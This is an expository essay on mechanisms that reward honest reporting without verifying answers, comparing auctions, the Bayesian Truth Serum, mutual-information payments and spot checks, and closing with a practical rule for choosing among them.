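The second-price auction is the standard example of a mechanism that makes honesty dominant without checking anyone's answer. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 10 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 6, any bid above 6 wins the object for 6, a gain of 4, and a lower bid gains nothing. If the best rival bid is 12, she could win only by paying 12, a loss of 2. Bidding exactly 10 gives the better result in both cases, because her bid decides whether she wins but not what she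 pays. (A group can still gain. If the rival agrees to bid nothing, she pays nothing.)

The seller doesn't need to verify what the object is worth to a bidder, because a bidder who misstates her value risks losing something she wants or paying too much for it. A reviewer has no such stake. She prefers more money to less whether she saw "high" or "low", and her signal affects her expected pay only by changing what she expects her colleague to say.

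No payment rule can make honesty dominant on a single unverified paper, in the way that honest bidding is, unless it pays the reviewer the same for either answer. Suppose the colleague is certain to say "high". A reviewer who saw "high" and one who saw "low" then face the same two payments, one for each answer. Honesty can be a best choice for both only if the payments are equal. The same reasoning applies if the colleague is certain to say "low".

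The dominance results for multi-task mechanisms avoid this problem by assuming that the colleague treats every paper alike. If he instead answers "high, low, high, low" without reading anything in Kong's four-paper mechanism, a reviewer who copies this pattern earns 1, while an honest one averages 0.

Economists often study only mechanisms that ask for honest reports, citing the revelation principle. By this principle, if a mechanism achieves some outcome in equilibrium, another mechanism can achieve it by asking each participant what she knows, with honesty as an equilibrium. In the proof, the principal does the strategic thinking for the participants. For example, in a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. If two bidders each think the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, each does best to bid half her own value. The seller can instead ask for their values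 and promise to enter half of each as a bid. Bidders with values of 10 and 6 can then report honestly, and the winner pays 5, as in the original auction.

The revelation principle is of limited help in peer prediction. If both reviewers always write "high" in equilibrium, the principle yields a mechanism in which they honestly report what they saw and the editor enters "high" regardless. The principle also assumes that agents can report everything they observe, which a form with two boxes doesn't allow. Finally, it relies on the principal keeping a promise about how the reports will be used, and a seller who promised to charge the winner 5 may not want to after learning that the object is worth 10 to her.

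### Asking agents to predict each other

Miller and colleagues' original mechanism needs a principal who knows the shared probabilities. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, which obtains the missing information from the agents. Each agent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her payment has two parts, which Schoenebeck and Yu describe as follows:

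- The information score is the logarithm of the share of agents who gave her answer, minus the logarithm of the share that another agent predicted for it.
- The prediction score applies the logarithmic scoring rule to her own prediction.

The information score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The dissatisfied buyer from the earlier example thinks the product is bad with probability 79%. The table's figures are for a very large crowd of honest buyers and are averaged over the agents whose predictions might be used.

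| Her answer | Score if the product is bad | Score if the product is good | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dissatisfied" | 0.38 | −0.73 | 0.15 |
| "Satisfied" | −0.30 | 0.22 | −0.19 |

A dissatisfied buyer expects most other buyers to be satisfied, but she still does better by reporting that she is dissatisfied. If the product is bad, 55% of buyers are dissatisfied, while satisfied buyers predicted that only 29% would be and dissatisfied buyers predicted 46%.

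The exact guarantee requires infinitely many agents because the mechanism treats the observed shares as true probabilities. Lehmann gives the example of a reviewer who predicts that 1 in 16 colleagues will recommend publication. Nobody can compare that prediction with the actual share unless there are at least 16 reports. Later versions work with three agents but lose the guarantee that honesty is the highest-paying equilibrium. Schoenebeck and Yu list a version that restores a form of this guarantee with six agents, provided the agents are alike.

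In most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their reward but didn't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one study he reviews, participants asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those making real donations gave 44%. The statement about honesty lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%. In another study, it lowered support for a hypothetical donation from 81% to 66%, compared with 40% when the donation was real. These results are evidence that the statement works, not that the formula does. Lehmann warns that the statement may be false, since honesty maximises the expected reward only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold. He finds better evidence for the formula in an experiment where participants saw their scores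 but not the statement, and claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

Schoenebeck and Yu's two mechanisms need only three agents and one question. The first, which Qiu and colleagues adapted, pays the source more when her answer improves an expert's forecast of the target's answer. The second pays the target for the same improvement. The target gains little by saying what everyone expects, because the expert's first forecast already gives that answer a high probability and leaves little to improve. By Bayes' rule, the factor by which the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer equals the factor by which the target's answer would raise the probability of the source's. The target therefore earns what she would have earned for helping to forecast the source's answer, which she does best by being honest.

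This depends on the logarithmic rule. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with the quadratic rule in which an honest target earns 0.0878 on average and a dishonest one earns 0.0990. They also show that the Bayesian Truth Serum is a special case of their second mechanism, with another agent's prediction as the first forecast and the rest of the crowd as the source.

Both mechanisms assume that the three agents share prior probabilities and that the source knows something relevant that the expert doesn't. The second condition gives some protection against shared cues. If all three reviewers can see a paper's length, and the source and target report it, the expert can predict the target's answer before the source reports, so the source's report doesn't improve the forecast. If only the source and target can see the length, reporting it improves the forecast by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.06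 for honest reports by three reviewers who are each right 89% of the time.

Honesty also gives the group a higher total score than any other equilibrium except a relabelling. Schoenebeck and Yu's theorem, as printed, extends this to every combination of strategies, which is too strong. In the running example, an expert who always starts by giving "high" a probability of 99% loses about 1.6 points on average, but the source gains 4.8, so the source could compensate the expert and leave both better off.

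### The guarantees side by side

The table applies when participants care only about their expected payment or, in the auction, about the object, and when the principal follows the rules.

| Method | Who cannot gain by misreporting | What the others may do | What somebody must know beforehand | What somebody must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts against outcomes | Any agent or group | Anything | Nothing about the agents | Every outcome |
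| Flat fee with random checks | Any agent or group, if the reward for passing a check is large enough | Anything | The cost of effort, and how much it improves a report | A random sample |
| Second-price auction | A lone bidder | Anything | Each bidder knows her own value | No one's value |
| Miller and colleagues' mechanism | A lone agent | Only report honestly | The principal and agents know the same probabilities | Nothing |
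| Bayesian Truth Serum | A lone agent; no other equilibrium pays the group more | Only report honestly | The agents share probabilities, and there are very many of them | Nothing |
| Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanisms | A lone agent; no other equilibrium pays the group more | Only report honestly | The agents share probabilities, and the source can add to what the expert knows | Nothing |
| Mutual-information payments | Any agent or group using only separate signals | Anything that treats all tasks alike and uses no shared cue | The tasks are similar, and there are enough of them to measure dependence | Nothing |

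The entries for mutual information describe Kong and Schoenebeck's ideal payment. Practical versions lose some of its properties, such as exactness or honesty as a dominant strategy. Among methods without verification, mutual-information payments still come closest to the classical guarantees. They fall short mainly when agents share a cue.

### When the principal can cheat

In the second-price auction with bids of 10 and 6, the winner owes 6. But if the bids are secret, the seller can invent a rival bid of 9.9 and collect 9.9. The winner can't object, because an honest auction could have produced the same price. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a deviation "safe" if everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if the principal prefers following the rules to any safe deviation.

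Akbarpour and Li cite a real case of this problem, in which a Connecticut auctioneer admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) predicts that bidders who expect such overcharging will bid as if they were in a first-price auction, so the seller no longer learns their true values.

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so the seller gains nothing by inventing another bid. But bidders have to guess how far below their value to bid. An ascending auction keeps honesty dominant and stays credible by limiting what the seller learns. The price rises until one bidder is left, and she never reveals how much further she would have gone. Suppose her value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, so the seller's best minimum price is 10, and the last rival leaves at 12. The seller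 could pretend that the rival is still bidding and push the price to 14, but the winner would stay only with probability 6/8, so he would collect 10.50 on average instead of 12.

Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can be credible, make honesty a dominant strategy and let everyone bid just once, all at the same time. Their result assumes that bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) notes that a bidder who values the object at 10 and bids 5 in a first-price auction would still accept a demand for 7, so she can't credibly threaten to refuse to pay more than her bid. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that a seller with private information about his own cost can't credibly run even the optimal first-price auction, though he can credibly run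 an ascending one.

Peer prediction is more vulnerable to cheating by the principal than a second-price auction is, because an editor who keeps whatever he doesn't pay out can always claim that a reviewer's colleague disagreed with her. A first-price auction avoids this problem by making the winner's payment depend only on her own bid, but peer prediction can't do the same. If a reviewer's pay depended only on her own report, she would send whichever answer paid more. So an editor who collects all the reports privately at once, and keeps the savings, can't run a peer-prediction scheme that is both credible and informative.

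Credible auctions assume the seller wants to maximize profit and remove the ways it could safely cheat to do so. Robertson and Koyejo instead change the principal's incentives by paying the overseer the sum of the agents' scores. The overseer may still inflate those scores, so another party must fund the payments and draw the shuffled pairs. That party has an incentive to keep the total low, so the design still requires trust, but in the funder instead of the overseer.

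Akbarpour and Li observe that the problem disappears in an auction if bidders announce their bids publicly and simultaneously. Publishing all the reviews, the critic and the draw would likewise let reviewers recompute their scores, but it would make the reviews less confidential. With random checks, an editor who owes $667 when a reviewer matches his verdict has a reason to invent a different verdict, so he should record his own before he sees the reviewer's. He can't invent the result if reports are checked against a public outcome such as the weather.

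### Can peer prediction reduce the number of checks?

If the editor can check some papers, it seems natural to use peer prediction for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared this hybrid with a scheme that pays a flat fee for every unchecked item. They found that the hybrid can need more checks. Their assumptions are:

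- The peer-prediction mechanism is "universal", meaning that it works for any number of agents from three up and the principal need not know how their signals are distributed.
- Each agent can make an effort to observe quality or can use a free cue. In the simplest case, all agents see the same cue and it has nothing to do with quality.
- A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, can give noisy but unbiased verdicts on some of the items.
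- The principal wants as few checks as possible and doesn't mind how much he pays, as when the reward is a grade.

Without any checks, no universal mechanism can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. Suppose a mechanism can elicit two kinds of information, and the first pays at least as well as the second. If the principal wants the second and the first is a cue that takes no effort to observe, agents who report the cue earn at least as much for less work. The mechanism can't correct for this because the reports don't reveal which kind of information they contain.

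The running example shows why adding checks to peer prediction is expensive. Suppose the effort of reading a paper is equivalent to losing 0.03 points, and reviewers can coordinate by reporting the paper's length. On checked papers, the editor uses Correlated Agreement to compare a reviewer with the trusted evaluator, which gives the reviewer 0.30 points for reporting honestly and 0 for reporting length. On unchecked papers, he either pays a flat fee or uses Correlated Agreement between reviewers, which gives each reviewer 0.30 points if both are honest and 0.50 if both report length.

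| Payment on unchecked papers | Aim | What the checks must make up for | Share of papers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Honesty is dominant | The cost of reading | 10% |
| Correlated Agreement | Honesty pays more than everyone reporting length | The cost of reading, and the 0.20 by which length pays more | 46% |
| Correlated Agreement | A lone reviewer would abandon length | The cost of reading, and the 0.50 she gives up by no longer matching the others | 66% |

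With peer prediction, the editor has to check at least 46% of the papers before honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. With the flat fee, checking 10% is enough to make honesty a dominant strategy, which is a stronger guarantee. A larger reward for passing a check would lower all three figures but not change their order.

Gao and colleagues prove the general result for any universal mechanism that has a cue equilibrium paying every agent at least as well as honesty when there are no checks and effort is free. They show that the universal mechanisms they knew of, including the scheme by Shnayder and colleagues that became Correlated Agreement, meet this condition when the cue takes each possible value equally often. For mechanisms in which agents also report predictions, they assume a symmetric scoring rule. Wright, Leyton-Brown and a colleague had already used the flat-fee approach for peer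 grading in a large class and reported that it worked well over three years.

The theorem is the strongest argument for verifying something, but it doesn't cover every combination of peers and checks. If the editor knows about length and compares only papers of similar length, reviewers who report length earn nothing on unchecked papers, so the theorem's condition fails unless they have another cue. The theorem also sets a demanding goal for the hybrid. If the editor only wants honesty to be an equilibrium, Correlated Agreement needs no checks in this example. Gao and colleagues add that the principal might do better by choosing what to check after seeing the reports, an option their model excludes.

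In a hierarchical scheme proposed by de Alfaro and others in 2015, a trusted evaluator checks the students in the top layer, and each student below is compared with a peer in the layer above. If the top layer is honest, students in the second layer gain nothing by using a cue, so they are honest too, and so on down. With three layers, if each student is the reference for five in the next layer, checking 5 students can support 155 in total. But the students must know which layer they are in, and errors at the top undermine every layer below.

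In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They rated each peer-prediction score by the share of tasks a checker with perfect knowledge would have to check to motivate effort equally well. In their simulation, 50 workers each labelled 50 of 500 tasks and earned prizes according to their rank. When workers made 60% of full effort, Correlated Agreement and two mutual-information scores did slightly worse than checking half of the tasks, while simply rewarding agreement did better than checking 60% of them. Kong's determinant score performed poorly because it was too noisy.

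The simulation behind these favorable figures leaves out coordination. Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report what they observe, and that a worker who makes less effort gets more random noise rather than a cue that others share. These assumptions matter because plain agreement ranks high in the simulation, even though workers could earn the maximum under that rule by always giving the same answer. The simulation supports peer prediction where laziness is the main worry and coordination is unlikely. Gao and colleagues' theorem is the better guide where agents can easily find a common cue, as copies of one language model probably can.

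Xu and colleagues also point out a practical limit on spot checks. A principal who can impose harsh penalties needs very few checks, but most real payments can't be negative. The principal must offer large prizes instead, which a fixed budget may not cover.

### A practical rule

The table suggests settling the following points in order:

1. If honest observation takes no effort and the agents have no reason to lie, pay a flat fee. An incentive scheme could only give them something to game.
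2. If the principal is allocating something that the agents want, use an auction. A second-price auction suits a seller whom the bidders trust, and an ascending auction suits one whom they don't.
3. If the outcome will become known while payment still matters, score forecasts against it.
4. If a trusted evaluator can judge a random sample, pay for agreement with the evaluator on that sample and a flat fee on the rest. Add peer prediction only if the agents are unlikely to share a cue, or if the principal knows the cue and can condition on it.
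5. If nobody can check anything but there are many similar questions, use mutual-information payments and condition on every cue that the principal can identify.
6. If there are only a few questions, use Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanisms when one agent can forecast another's answer well, or the Bayesian Truth Serum when the crowd is large.

For the last two, someone other than the scorer should fund the payments, and the scorer should commit to the procedure before seeing any reports. If the agents share a cue that the principal can't identify, and he can't check even a small sample, none of the methods in the table ensures that honesty pays best. He should then keep the stakes low enough that coordinating isn't worth the effort.
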